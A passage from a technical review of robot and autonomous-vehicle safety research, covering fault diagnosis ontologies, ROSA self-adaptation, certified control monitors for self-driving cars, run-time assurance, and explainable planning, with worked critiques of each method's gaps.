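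Memory could be a bigger problem on long missions. The ontology takes only 2 KB when empty, but once filled it needs about 25 times as much space as the raw data, so 112 KB of readings become 2,800 KB. By the same ratio, the 10-millisecond result corresponds to about 88 KB of readings. Mitchell and colleagues report about 15 milliseconds for 3 megabytes. A robot that stayed on an offshore platform for months would have to discard or summarise old readings, and its designers would have to decide how much history a diagnosis needs.

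### From a diagnosis to a stopped robot

Mitchell and colleagues demonstrate what the robot does with a diagnosis. The Husky had completed both scans and was returning to its base when extra code simulated three problems.

| Simulated problem | What the robot did | What the operator could do |
|---|---|---|
| The motor temperature rose towards its limit | Sent a warning and continued | Stop the mission |
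| Software used too much memory or processor time | Sent a warning and continued | Stop the mission |
| The battery charge fell to the fault level | Stopped and reported why | Arrange for recovery |

The software has two thresholds for each quantity. When a reading reaches the warning threshold, the robot alerts the operator and carries on unless the operator objects (roughly level 4b on the PACT scale). At the fault threshold, it stops and then informs the operator (level 5a). A small monitoring program receives fault messages from the ontology and sends the stop command.

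The robot therefore chooses between continuing and stopping. The design also includes a strategy for driving to a safe recovery zone when a failure is approaching, and the paper mentions, in a list of challenges, removing objectives from the plan when the battery is low. But in the demonstration, the robot stopped where it was and waited for someone to fetch it. In a narrow passage on a real platform, it might block the way for the people who came to help, and fetching it would require one of the trips the robot was supposed to save.

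The battery check also uses a fixed charge threshold, regardless of how far the robot has to travel. A robot might therefore stop 2 metres from its dock with plenty of charge to reach it, or continue past the last point from which it could return.

The published pseudocode, an outline of the program in near-English, has a more specific fault. When the motor temperature is above its maximum, the program stops the mission and notifies the user. It then checks whether the temperature is above the lower warning threshold, which it must be, and asks the operator whether to stop the mission. If the operator answers no, the next instruction is "mission continues". Read literally, that instruction could restart a robot whose motor is dangerously hot, although Mitchell and colleagues state that fault thresholds always take priority over warnings. The program on the robot may differ from the outline.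 Model checking, which Benjumea and colleagues applied to their agent's stopping rule, could find this kind of error quickly.

The demonstration tested how the robot responds to a fault more than how it detects one. The low charge was simulated, so the test showed that the robot stops when its software receives a low reading, but not that the reading would be accurate for an ageing battery in the cold. Mitchell and colleagues also assumed stable communications, and installed a wireless base station to help provide them. If the Husky had lost its connection, as the drone with the damaged antenna did, it could still have stopped itself, but the operator would not have learned why.

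### What the operator sees

The robot reports through a digital twin, a computer model of the robot and its surroundings updated with live data. When the battery reached its fault level, the twin displayed an error message and coloured the base of the virtual robot red. The operator could also look up less urgent information, such as the battery's other readings.

The twin can also preview a movement so that the operator can check it before sending the command. When the operator moves a slider, a translucent "ghost" arm shows where one of the Husky's two arms would go. In another test, the researchers simulated a motor fault in an arm, and the twin coloured the arms red. Someone standing near the robot can use an augmented-reality display to see the same colours over the real machine, along with a description of its condition in ordinary language.

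This is much easier to take in than a stream of sensor readings, and a red base directs attention to roughly the right place. But a colour can't express much about the cause. For the hot motor, a useful message would be: "Right motor and its driver are both too hot. Possible causes: driver fault, motor fault, stuck wheel. The wheel has no sensor." The engineer would then know what to bring and what to look at first. A message that named only the driver would be shorter, but it would hide the uncertainty when the operator has to decide whether to continue or stop.

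The threshold labels could also confuse people. In the pseudocode, the program asks the operator about a warm motor when its temperature reaches "critical", but the robot stops when the battery reaches "critical". If the display used the same labels, an operator who had learned from the motor warnings that "critical" leaves time to decide would wrongly expect the same for the battery.

An earlier paper, *Self-Certification and Safety Compliance for Robotics Platforms* (Zaki, Flynn and colleagues, 2020), presented the twin as supporting decisions and trust for operators of varying skill levels. Mitchell and colleagues also describe gains in trust and awareness but report no test with operators. Researchers could easily show people the red robot and its message, then ask what had failed and what they would do next. Without such a test, the twin's benefits are a reasonable expectation based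 on its design.

### Changing the software as well as the task

A robot that can only continue or stop makes limited use of a good diagnosis. *ROSA* (Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives a robot more options. The system also has a knowledge base, but this one covers what the robot can still do. It records which functions each action needs, which sets of components can provide each function, and the conditions under which each set works. When a condition fails, ROSA marks the affected option as unfeasible and selects another.

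Silva and colleagues tested ROSA on a simulated underwater vehicle that has to find a pipeline and then inspect it.

| What happens | What becomes unfeasible | What the vehicle does instead |
|---|---|---|
| A thruster fails | The normal way of maintaining motion | Starts a program to recover the thruster |
| The visibility reading drops below 3.25 | Searching from the highest of three altitudes | Searches from the medium or low altitude |
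| The battery drops below 25% | Searching for and inspecting the pipeline | Goes to recharge |

When its battery is low, the vehicle needs both a different action and different software to carry it out. The researchers call changing both together task-and-architecture co-adaptation. They take another example from earlier work, in which a ground robot's shortest route has obstacles. Only the robot's depth camera with one particular positioning program is accurate enough for that route. If the camera fails, the robot has to switch to its laser scanner and take a longer route without obstacles. ROSA can represent this case, but Silva and colleagues could not run it because the original simulation wasn't publicly available.

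A simple check links the knowledge base to the planner. Before starting an action, the robot's control program queries the knowledge base to see whether the action is feasible, so the vehicle never begins an inspection that the knowledge base already rules out. A programmer can also add a new condition without rewriting the mission. To add recharging, Silva and colleagues only had to describe the new action and give the two existing actions a minimum battery level.

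In the simulation, the vehicle overcame all three problems. It performed better with ROSA than with no adaptation, and about as well as with two other adaptation methods, even though the methods took different amounts of time to react. The case for ROSA therefore depends more on how easy it is to maintain. One of the alternatives was a behaviour tree, a branching set of instructions that in this case mixed the mission with the rules for adapting it. ROSA keeps the two apart, so under some simplifying assumptions the number of entries needed for an action is:

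10 + 6s + 3p

Here, s is the number of alternative sets of components and p is the number of alternative settings. An action with one alternative set and two alternative settings needs 10 + 6 + 6 = 22 entries. The model grows steadily as engineers add options, although Silva and colleagues caution that the number of entries doesn't measure how hard each one is to write.

Like the Husky's, ROSA's battery rule uses a fixed percentage that doesn't account for the distance to the charger. In the tests the battery ran down in 200 seconds, so if it drains evenly, a vehicle at 25% has 50 seconds of power left, which may not be enough to reach a distant charger. ROSA at least sends the vehicle to recharge while it still has power to move.

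The two systems could complement each other. The Husky's ontology is meant to diagnose faults, while ROSA starts from a known fault, such as a failed thruster, and determines what the robot can still do. If they were combined, a wrong diagnosis would lead to a wrong adaptation. For example, if the Husky attributed the heat to the driver when a wheel was stuck, a system like ROSA might switch to a configuration that put less load on the driver and keep trying to turn the wheel. ROSA's evaluation measured search time, the length of pipeline inspected and reaction time, so it offers no evidence about whether an operator would understand the change.

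*Ontology-Grounded World Models for Failure Diagnosis and Closed-Loop Repair* (2026) requires a diagnosis of a failed robot task to keep the exact relation that was violated and the objects involved, such as which object should have been inside which container. A program can use these details to choose a correction, and they would also be a good basis for a message to a person. The paper does not claim that a general checker enforces this requirement while the robot runs. *A Methodology for Designing Knowledge-Driven Missions for Robots* (2026) presents a method and software for adding a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts) to existing robots, partly to make their operation easier to explain.

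Other researchers have continued to work on adaptation itself. *Plan your Self-Adaptation! Ontology-Mediated Task and Architecture Co-adaptation Planning for Robots* (2026) uses an ontology to plan changes to the task and the software together. *Lifelong Robot Recomposition via Persistent Categorical Modeling for Unified Task-Driven Co-Design* (2026) criticises existing frameworks for choosing from a list of software variants that engineers wrote in advance, and proposes generating new combinations of hardware, software and behaviour instead. Its model can also show why a configuration is infeasible and how much would have to change, which is close to what an operator needs to know when a robot is 5 Wh short.

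A fixed list does make certification easier, though. ROSA's underwater vehicle has three search altitudes and two ways of maintaining motion, so an assessor could examine all six combinations before the vehicle enters the water. Silva and colleagues suggest that a future version might learn its own constraint values while running, such as the minimum visibility for a high-altitude search. The vehicle might then search more efficiently, but it would be changing the limits it checks itself against, and an assessor who had approved a minimum of 3.25 would need to know how far that value could change.

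## A car controller that must prove each action safe

An assessor cannot examine in advance everything that a self-driving car's neural networks might conclude about a road. Certified control, developed at MIT with the Toyota Research Institute, therefore requires evidence for each action. The car's main controller proposes an action, such as continuing at the present speed, and attaches a certificate, a selection of sensor readings meant to show that the action is safe. A small separate monitor checks the certificate and blocks the action if the check fails. *Certified Control for Self-Driving Cars* (Jackson, DeCastro and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea, and *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account.

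Such a certificate covers one action for a fraction of a second, and no regulator issues it. Before the car is on the road, its designers write the criteria and an argument that any action meeting them is safe. Engineers would derive the drone's monitors from its safety case, but the car's controller must produce a small safety case of its own many times a second.

### Why checking is easier than finding

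Finding an answer can take far more work than checking one. *“Certified Control” Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (Richmond, 2020) describes a program that sometimes needed more than 20 seconds to find the ground in a laser scan. The monitor checked the program's answer in about a thousandth of a second.

A program that only checks can also be short enough to verify, whereas verifying a large program takes a huge amount of work. Jackson and colleagues give the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 10,000 lines of code. Verifying it took 25 to 30 person-years and about 200,000 lines of proof. For a neural network that recognises pedestrians, nobody can even write down precisely what a correct answer would be.

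Perception is also a common source of failure in self-driving cars. *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars* (Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of nearly 160,000 disengagements of self-driving systems. Perception errors directly caused 21% of them.

An ordinary monitor that reads the sensors itself is also hard to make both accurate and simple enough to verify. For example, a monitor that brakes whenever at least 10% of the laser readings are too close will miss a motorcycle that accounts for 8% of them, and will brake on an empty road if falling snow accounts for 15%. A good snow filter would help with both problems, but would probably make the monitor too complex to verify. In certified control, the controller does the filtering, by any method, including machine learning. If it filters badly, it should be unable to produce a certificate that passes the monitor's check.

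### Evidence that the lane is clear

The first certificate uses LiDAR, a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses. Each reading shows that nothing blocked the straight line between the scanner and the point where the pulse was reflected. With enough readings spread across the lane, no large obstacle can be standing in front of them. The process has four steps:

1. The controller discards the points that it takes for snow, mainly those with few neighbours, and selects enough of the rest to cover the lane. In one scan, this reduced more than 25,000 points to about 70.
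2. The monitor checks that every selected point is at least the car's stopping distance away.
3. It projects the points onto an imaginary upright plane at the stopping distance and checks that they span the lane's cross-section from side to side and top to bottom.
4. It checks that no gap between neighbouring points, or between neighbouring rows of points, is too large.

Richmond gives a stopping distance of 96 m at 70 mph, and one possible setting allows gaps of up to 90 cm at that distance. Suppose that a mailbox 25 cm wide stands 10 m ahead. Because it is so close, it hides a much wider strip of the plane behind it:

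0.25 m × (96 / 10) = 2.4 m

A controller that wants to continue at 70 mph has to do something about the readings from the mailbox.

| What the controller does | Why the monitor rejects the certificate |
|---|---|
| Includes some or all of the readings | They are 10 m away, and the minimum is 96 m |
| Leaves them out | They leave a gap of 2.4 m, and the limit is 90 cm |
| Leaves out that whole side of the lane | The points no longer reach the edge of the lane |
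| Invents distant points to fill the gap | The points lack a valid signature from the scanner |

The last row requires the scanner to sign its readings cryptographically. Richmond found that the fastest method signed and verified 100 points in 1.4 milliseconds, and a new scan arrives every 50 milliseconds. The researchers tested signing in simulation but did not add it to their LiDAR experiments on a model car.

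Smaller obstacles can remain hidden. A stationary motorcycle 80 cm wide fits inside the permitted gap until it is about 85 m away, which is too close for a car that needs 96 m to stop. If the car then brakes evenly, it will hit the motorcycle at about 23 mph. The monitor allows the controller to brake earlier but can't be relied on to make it do so.

Richmond says that this setting would establish the absence of a car, though not of a motorcycle. That is true for the car's width but not its height, because the Velodyne scanner used in the experiments has only 16 rows of lasers, spaced 2 degrees apart. At 96 m, neighbouring rows are 3.4 m apart, and a car 1.5 m tall could fit between them. A row is certain to hit the car only within about 43 m. A monitor using this scanner at 70 mph would have to reject every certificate or accept gaps taller than a car.

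The certificate also describes the lane only as it is now. A cyclist who will enter the lane in one second is still outside the area the monitor checks, and a car at 70 mph covers 31 m in that second. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding rules for crossing traffic.

### A monitor of 32 lines

The LiDAR monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the part of the controller that produces the certificate. This comparison slightly overstates the difference, because 2,064 of the controller's lines belong to two general-purpose libraries. The monitor is short enough to verify by hand, and Jackson and colleagues did so. They kept it short partly by making the controller sort the points first. Richmond's earlier monitor had 82 lines.

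The proof shows that the code matches its written specification, but the specification has a gap. The controller supplies the rows of points and, separately, a list of the rows' heights. The monitor uses the list to check that the rows reach from the top of the lane's cross-section to the bottom, but never checks that the list has one height per row. A controller could list ten heights and supply points for only the top five rows. The certificate would then pass every published check with no evidence about the lower half of the lane, where a fallen branch would be. One more line of code, comparing the number of heights with the number of rows, would fix this.

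The guarantee about an obstacle's height is slightly wrong too. Points may lie above or below the stated height of their row. Jackson and colleagues add this deviation to the spacing between rows once, but it can occur at both ends of a gap. If rows are 20 cm apart and points may deviate by 3 cm, an obstacle 25 cm tall can go undetected, although the stated limit is 23 cm. They checked the geometry with an automated prover, but only for points along a single line, where this problem doesn't arise.

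The published certificate contains the stopping distance and the permitted gaps. If the monitor accepted these limits from the controller, a fault that changed the stopping distance to 9 m would make the monitor approve the mailbox. The monitor on the model car used a fixed distance instead.

### Confetti, cables and moving traffic

The researchers tested the LiDAR monitor on a one-tenth-scale car. They dropped paper confetti in front of it to simulate snow, and the monitor accepted the certificate when the way ahead was clear. They then hung up plastic cables to represent sparse branches and altered the controller to filter them out as snow. The monitor found the gap and rejected the certificate. Both results match what the design predicts, but Jackson and colleagues don't report how many trials they ran or how often the monitor was wrong. Wang (2020) describes the successful tests as "simple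 scenarios" in a related thesis, *Testing certified control for LIDAR and vision perception*.

Reducing the certificate to about 70 points cut the monitor's checking time from 3.26 milliseconds to 0.59. The controller, which does not need to be verified, took 2.7 milliseconds longer to choose the points, so the total time hardly changed.

This certificate would be hard to use in traffic because it treats everything as stationary. A car travelling at 70 mph would have to stay at least 96 m behind another, even if both were moving at the same speed. Guajardo and colleagues address this by having the controller group the LiDAR points into objects and give each object a velocity. If the car in front is travelling at 60 mph and both can brake equally hard, the required distance for the car at 70 mph falls to about 25 m (assuming the whole 96 m is braking distance).

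If the controller groups a pedestrian's points with those of a moving car, the monitor treats the pedestrian as moving at the car's velocity and allows too little distance. The monitor therefore checks that the points in each object are close together and move at compatible speeds. It also checks that the points cover the scene densely enough, that points labelled as ground are at ground level, and that no object is within the distance needed to stop.

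Guajardo and colleagues tried four scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator. One was based on the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian crossing the road with a bicycle. The controller had grouped the scanner's points correctly, but the monitor calculated that the bicycle was too close for the car's speed and would have triggered emergency braking. The checks don't yet allow for sensor noise, and a surface scanned nearly edge-on can fail them because its neighbouring points are at very different distances.

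### Evidence of the lane

A clear path is useful only if the car knows where its lane is. The second certificate contains a camera image, two curves for the lane's edges as seen from above, and the numbers needed to convert between that view and the camera's. The monitor applies two tests:

1. In the geometric test, it measures the distance between the curves at several places. The distance must stay nearly constant and match the local standard, which is 12 feet for a US freeway.
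2. In the image test, it picks out edges and bright areas in the picture and lays each curve over them. The best match must lie on the proposed curve and be strong enough.

The first test rejects lines that converge or are too far apart. The second rejects a well-shaped lane that doesn't match any markings. Jackson and colleagues ran both on recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, including a rainy night. The monitor caught several errors in openpilot's lane detection, and openpilot corrected all of them itself within a few seconds. Each check took 0.18 seconds on average. A car at 70 mph travels more than 5 m in that time, so the monitor would have to be faster in a real car.

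It also rejected correct lanes when a line was badly faded or when cars queuing at a traffic light hid the markings. Jackson and colleagues suggest that self-driving cars may need better-painted roads. A designer could instead relax the criteria and would have a record of how much weaker the evidence had become.

A more dangerous error is mistaking sunlight on a concrete barrier for a lane line, which may explain why one Tesla nearly drove into a barrier. In that case the geometric test would have rejected the line, but a reflection with the right shape could pass both tests. The researchers therefore also required LiDAR points from the proposed lines to lie on the ground. They tested this with two strips of tape, one on the floor and one on a raised platform. The strips looked like a normal lane to the camera, but the monitor rejected them.

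In that test, the monitor had to trust the controller about where the ground was. Richmond later made the controller prove this too, using points from the scanner's lowest row and a dense patch of points elsewhere on the road. The method assumes a flat road, so it doesn't work on hilly roads.

None of these tests would detect old lane markings left after roadworks, which are parallel, visible and on the ground but no longer mark the edges of the lane. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the lane certificate is less trustworthy than the LiDAR one, because lanes, unlike physical obstacles, are a social convention.

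### Backup controllers and certification at run time

When the monitor rejects an action, certified control usually stops the car. In run-time assurance, an older and more general approach, a monitor switches to a simpler backup controller. Jackson and colleagues describe how the Boeing 777 runs a complex flight controller alongside a second one based on the control laws of the older 747, which keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's limits.

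The Simplex architecture is a general version of this. Engineers first define the safe states, such as those without a collision. They then find the smaller set of these states from which the backup can always keep the system safe, and the monitor switches to the backup before the system leaves that set. A car that is 100 m from a wall and needs 96 m to stop is still in the smaller set. At 90 m the car hasn't hit anything, but the backup can no longer stop it in time.

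ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is an aviation industry standard for run-time assurance, which it presents as an alternative to assuring a complex function fully at design time. An aircraft could then use software not developed to traditional aerospace standards, provided that the components that keep the software within bounds meet design-assurance requirements. The 2017 edition covered only unmanned aircraft. The 2021 edition covers aircraft systems more generally and was still current in April 2026.

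A backup controller doesn't protect against perception errors. If the car's software fails to detect the wall, the monitor will calculate that the car has plenty of room and leave the main controller in charge. Certified control addresses this failure but has less to offer once it has rejected an action. The two could work together, with a rejected certificate triggering a switch to a backup controller that can pull the car over.

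Both approaches complete part of the safety argument only while the system is running. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, had argued for this in general terms. Traditional certification requires the finished software and all the evidence for it, but some systems choose or create functions while they run. In *Runtime Certification* (2008), he proposed basing approval on explicit goals, evidence and arguments, so that software could check some of the evidence during operation. In his slides *Certifying for the Unexpected*, he doubted that monitoring individual requirements would be effective, because they are too local and seldom violated. A certificate for a clear lane fits his proposal better, because it supports a claim about the safety of the whole car.

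Schneider et al. describe a later form of runtime certification called ConSerts. Engineers prepare a formal safety argument with several variants in advance, and the final certification step takes place at run time. Their example is a group of vehicles driving closely together, where the safety of each depends partly on the others. A certified controller, by contrast, doesn't need prepared variants and can justify an action in any way that meets the monitor's criteria.

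### When a check fails

With certified control, the car's main controller doesn't have to be trusted, but the sensors, the monitor and the brakes still do. A signature shows that a reading came from the scanner and that nobody changed it afterwards, but the reading can still be wrong. Richmond notes that signatures don't protect against someone who puts reflective surfaces on the road.

The monitor accepts only positive evidence of safety, so a broken scanner or a crashed controller leads to a stop. In one version of the lane system, the monitor also stops the car if no certificate arrives for 0.8 seconds. At 70 mph the car travels 25 m in that time, and the designers would have to add those 25 m to the stopping distance.

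The same strictness causes false alarms. By the earlier arithmetic, a clump of snow 1 cm wide passing 1 m in front of the scanner hides 96 cm of the plane at 96 m, which is more than the permitted gap. With 20 scans a second, the monitor checks 72,000 certificates an hour. If it wrongly rejected one in a million, the car would brake for no reason about once every 14 hours of driving. Jackson and colleagues accept that needless stops become a problem where stopping is risky, as on a motorway. They suggest combining evidence from several scans, so that the next scan can fill a patch missing from the last. The monitor would then need a memory, which would make it harder to verify.

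The certificate is of limited help to a passenger who wants to know why the car braked, because it is designed for a program to check. The monitor can identify which check failed and where the gap was. It can't determine whether the gap came from a mailbox, a clump of snow or a fault in the filter, and a paper bag can leave the same gap as a falling rock. The car could therefore truthfully report at most that it braked because it couldn't confirm that the lane was clear, not that there was an obstacle ahead.

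## An underwater vehicle and a rover that explain a change of plan

A robot that follows a plan can often give a fuller reason than the braking car can, because the plan records what each later step needs. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) lists six questions that people might ask about such a plan. The first four are why the plan contains an action, why it leaves another out, why it is better than the person's own idea, and why something can't be done. The last two arise while the robot is working: why it needs to replan now, and why it doesn't. A good answer about replanning may have to cover both what changed and why it matters, since an operator may have noticed the change without understanding its significance.

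### A route that closes ahead of the vehicle

The example is an underwater vehicle from the PANDORA project, which travels between waypoints and observes inspection points from them. The planner gives each action a start time and a duration. This is part of the plan, put into words:

| Start | Action | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 215.329 | Observe inspection point 7 from waypoint 26 | 10.000 |
| 225.330 | Correct position at waypoint 26 | 10.000 |
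| … | Ten more actions | … |
| 384.783 | Travel from waypoint 25 to waypoint 32 | 16.710 |
| 401.494 | Travel from waypoint 32 to waypoint 36 | 21.451 |
| 422.946 | Observe inspection point 9 from waypoint 36 | 10.000 |
| 432.947 | Correct position at waypoint 36 | 10.000 |
| 442.948 | Observe inspection point 15 from waypoint 36 | 10.000 |

Software called ROSPlan carries out the plan and keeps a knowledge base, a store of what the vehicle currently believes. It also builds a filter, the set of facts that the plan depends on, in three steps:

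1. It collects the preconditions of every action in the plan.
2. It keeps those that are static facts, which the vehicle's own actions never change, such as "waypoints 32 and 36 are connected".
3. It adds the objects that these facts mention, here the two waypoints.

If S is the set of static facts and pre(a) the preconditions of action a, the facts in the filter are:

S ∩ (pre(a₁) ∪ pre(a₂) ∪ … ∪ pre(aₙ))

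The software compares every change in the knowledge base with the filter. While observing inspection point 7, the vehicle finds that waypoints 32 and 36 are not connected. The software deletes the fact that they are connected, which violates the filter, so the vehicle has to replan. The software uses the same record to explain that the action at 401.494 can no longer run because the connection it needs is gone.

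The vehicle detects this about 186 time units (presumably seconds) before it was due to make the trip, with twelve other actions in between. If it had checked only the preconditions of its next action, it would have travelled to waypoint 32 before detecting it.

However, the filter does not cover facts that are not static, such as battery charge. The inspection robot with 35 Wh would still have to simulate the rest of its plan to notice that it was running short.

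The filter can also cause needless replanning because, as Fox and colleagues describe it, the software builds the filter once, from the whole plan. The vehicle used the link from waypoint 1 to waypoint 2 at the start of the mission, and no later action in the published part of the plan needs it. If that link closed at time 300, the fact would still be in the filter, and the vehicle would replan. The software could avoid this by removing facts that no remaining action needs.

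The report also names an action, but the operator probably cares more about the inspection. Causal links would help. In *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (Borrajo and Veloso, 2024), a causal link records which action produces a fact and which later action needs it. The trip at 401.494 puts the vehicle at waypoint 36, where it needs to be to observe points 9 and 15. With these links, the vehicle could report: "The route from waypoint 32 to 36 is closed. I am looking for another way to reach inspection points 9 and 15."

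Borrajo and Veloso use causal links mainly to take advantage of favorable changes. In their example, a robot has to collect two objects from different rooms, and another agent hands it the second object early. The software deletes grasping that object from the plan, then the preparation for grasping it, then the trip to its room. This reduces the remaining plan from five actions to two. Each deletion has a recorded reason, so a repair like this should be easier to explain than a new plan. It can be slightly less efficient, though. In one test with 20 objects, the robot that repaired its plan carried out 53 actions, and the robot that replanned from scratch carried out 49.

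### Why this plan and not another?

People often ask about a plan because they expected a different one. A contrastive question has the form "why A rather than B?", where B is the alternative the person has in mind. For *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed plans from three scenarios to 15 people and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and about 90% of the total were contrastive questions about a particular decision. In the most common type, with 75 questions, people asked why the plan contained an action rather than leaving it out.

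The study looked at people who already knew the planning model well. Krarup and colleagues also describe an automated drilling system whose users at first asked mainly how the model worked, and asked about individual decisions only once they trusted it. A new operator may therefore have questions that a comparison of two plans doesn't answer.

The method for answering a contrastive question has four steps:

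1. The person asks, for example, why Rover 0 took the rock sample rather than Rover 1.
2. The software turns the alternative into a constraint: Rover 0 may not take the sample.
3. The planner solves the problem again under that constraint.
4. The person compares the new plan with the original.

This question comes from a second example by Fox and colleagues, in which two rovers must analyse a rock and some soil, photograph an object, and send back the results. A plan is better the less time it takes.

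| Constraint | Cost | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.003 | Rover 0 samples the rock and Rover 1 does the rest |
| Rover 0 may not sample the rock | 63.006 | Rover 1 does everything |
| The same, but Rover 0 must do something | 63.006 | Rover 1 does everything and Rover 0 makes a pointless trip |
| The same, but Rover 0 must achieve a goal | – | The planner finds no plan |

The person's alternative takes 10.003 time units longer than the original plan. Rover 1 sends the rock data last, which adds 10 time units, whereas in the original the rovers send it while Rover 1 is still travelling and sampling.

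But the comparison doesn't explain why Rover 0 has so little to do. Rover 0 can't reach the soil site and doesn't carry the camera needed for the photograph. Fox and colleagues take this explanation from the problem specification, since the new plans show only how efficient each alternative would be.

A comparison can also show that the robot had no particular reason for choosing one plan over another. Suppose the operator of the battery robot asks why it skipped point 4 rather than point 2. Both plans use the same energy, so the planner could have chosen either. If the operator is worried about a weld at point 4, they can ask for the plan that skips point 2 instead. Krarup and colleagues allow for such preferences, which the planner's model often lacks. They treat the exchange as a negotiation in which the person keeps adding constraints until they are satisfied, and the person may decide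 that their own plan is better than the planner's.

Negotiation is only practical if the planner answers quickly. Krarup and colleagues tested randomly generated questions on an ordinary computer, using standard planning problems. For every problem, the median extra planning time was under 4 seconds, counting only the first plan found. The longest delay was 117 seconds, and one question cut the planning time by 245 seconds. The test they cite doesn't support their conclusion that the extra time is no worse for harder problems. They read a p-value below 0.05 as evidence that the easy and hard problems gave equal results, but such a value normally indicates a difference.

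People most often asked questions that removed an action. In two of the four crew-scheduling problems, the planner never found a plan for these questions in the time allowed. "There is no other plan" would be a good answer if the crew really needs the action, but running out of time does not prove it. Fox and colleagues note that planners are generally poor at proving that no plan exists, and suggest using model checking instead.

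The new plan can also be misleading. If the person inserts an action, the planner may undo it and carry on as before. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) warns that the second plan may differ from the first in ways unrelated to the question. Many planners also don't guarantee that a valid plan is the best one, so a worse second plan doesn't prove that the person's idea is worse, because the planner may have missed a better plan that uses it.

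### A rover that answers from its log

A robot can explain a decision by looking up what led to it instead of making a second plan. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, describe a wheeled rover that patrols waypoints in a nuclear waste store. On the way from waypoint A to B, it interprets its sensor data as showing an obstacle and drives to C instead. When the operator asks why, the rover answers that its sensors show an obstacle between A and B, and that it is not supposed to collide with obstacles.

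To make this possible, the design sends all of the rover's information to one place, which contains a rational agent and an explainer. The explainer stores the sensor data, the beliefs that the agent drew from it and the plan that those beliefs triggered. If another part of the rover could act without sending information to the explainer, the explainer would have no record from which to explain the action. The architecture is a proposal, first presented at a workshop in August 2022, and Luckcuck and colleagues had not implemented it.

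A prototype of the explaining part already existed. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, adapted a tool that helps programmers find errors in rational agents. While the agent runs, the software records a trace, a log of events such as gaining a belief, selecting a plan or carrying out an action. When a user asks about an action, the software works backwards through the trace. For the rover, the chain of reasons would look like this:

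1. The rover drove to C because it had selected a plan that contained this action.
2. It selected that plan because it believed that an obstacle blocked the way to B.
3. It believed this because of something it had perceived.

At each step, the software looks for the most recent earlier event that fits. Every task has a number because an agent can work on several tasks in turn. Without these numbers, the software might explain the trip to C with a plan that the rover had selected for another task.

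The complete trace is far too long to show an operator. In one example, it takes seven entries to record that a robot has adopted the goal of holding a piece of rubble. The software therefore leaves out most events, and by default stops once it has explained why the agent selected a plan or started a task. It also doesn't mention that the earlier steps of the plan succeeded, because Koeman and colleagues think people don't usually count this as a reason.

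For the rover, the default answer would probably stop at the second step. The operator would read that an obstacle blocked the way and have to click on that belief to learn that it came from a sensor. Luckcuck and colleagues give a better answer in this respect, because they mention the sensors from the start.

The software also has to translate the agent's internal terms into English, using a dictionary that programmers write for each application. For example, the dictionary changes "enactRoute(route2, t2)" into "enact route2 with target t2". A mistake in the dictionary would give the operator a false explanation even if the trace were correct.

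The prototype can't yet answer "why not" questions, which limits its use for a question like "why C instead of B?". Its explanations can also omit why the agent chose one suitable plan over another. When several plans suit the situation, the agent by default takes whichever comes first in its program. If the rover had suitable plans for going to C and to D, it would choose C because a programmer had listed that plan first. The explanation would correctly say that the conditions for going to C were met, but it wouldn't mention that the conditions for going to D were met too. The trace records all the suitable plans, so the software could report the alternatives.

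Koeman and colleagues tried the prototype on an agent that guides a drone between the legs of an oil rig and chooses a route according to the wind and the acceptable risk. The agent's developers said the explanations would be useful to the drone's operators. This is encouraging, but developers know what the internal terms mean and what the agent is likely to do, so they are poor substitutes for operators.

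Luckcuck and colleagues would also let people ask about actions that the rover hasn't taken. An inspector might ask why the rover can't go to waypoint X, which is too close to a drum of radioactive waste. The explainer would pass the instruction to the agent as a "dry run", and the agent would report which rule blocked it. Engineers would have to modify the agent for this, and keep the dry run disconnected from the wheels. If the programmer had forgotten the rule about drums, no rule would block the instruction, and a connected rover might drive to X. Each dry run tests only one instruction, so it can't replace model checking.

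### When the operator's picture is wrong

A reason from the trace may still make no sense to an operator who misunderstands how the robot works. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, give the example of Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm. It has to tuck in the arm and lower its torso before driving, or it may fall over. To move a block, it picks the block up, tucks, drives and puts the block down. An operator who doesn't know about the risk of falling expects the other three actions but sees no reason for the tuck.

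Model reconciliation treats an explanation as a correction to the person's model of the robot and its task. The software looks for the smallest set of corrections that makes the robot's plan the best one, or one of the best, in the person's corrected model. If π is the robot's plan, M is the corrected model, C(π, M) is the cost of the plan in that model and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest possible plan, the corrections must achieve:

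C(π, M) = C*(M)

If all actions count equally, the robot's plan has four actions, and the best plan in the operator's original model has three. Adding the requirement that the arm be tucked for driving is enough to make sense of the robot's behaviour, because the best plan in the corrected model also has four actions.

The smallest explanation can stop working when the operator learns more. Suppose they find out that driving also requires a lowered torso, but don't know that tucking the arm lowers it. They will now expect a separate crouching action, and the robot's plan will look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues also define an explanation that remains valid whatever else the operator learns from the robot's model. Here, that explanation is that tucking the arm lowers the torso and that driving requires a lowered torso.

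An operator who knows only the two facts in this more durable explanation would think that crouching without tucking was just as good, because both plans would have four actions. The definition counts a tie as success, but the operator might reasonably ask why the robot tucked its arm.

Chakraborti and colleagues tested the method by deleting facts from copies of standard planning models to represent a person's mistakes. In a block-stacking problem with ten deletions, the smallest explanation contained two or three facts, and the durable one contained three to five. In a delivery problem with five deletions, the smallest explanation contained four or five facts, so it was at most one fact shorter than a full list of the deletions. Search time rose steeply with the number of differences between the models. For one block-stacking problem, the software took 18.5 seconds with three differences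 and 6,804 seconds, almost two hours, with ten.

Size alone doesn't determine which explanation to give. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that several explanations can be equally small, and that people value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory.

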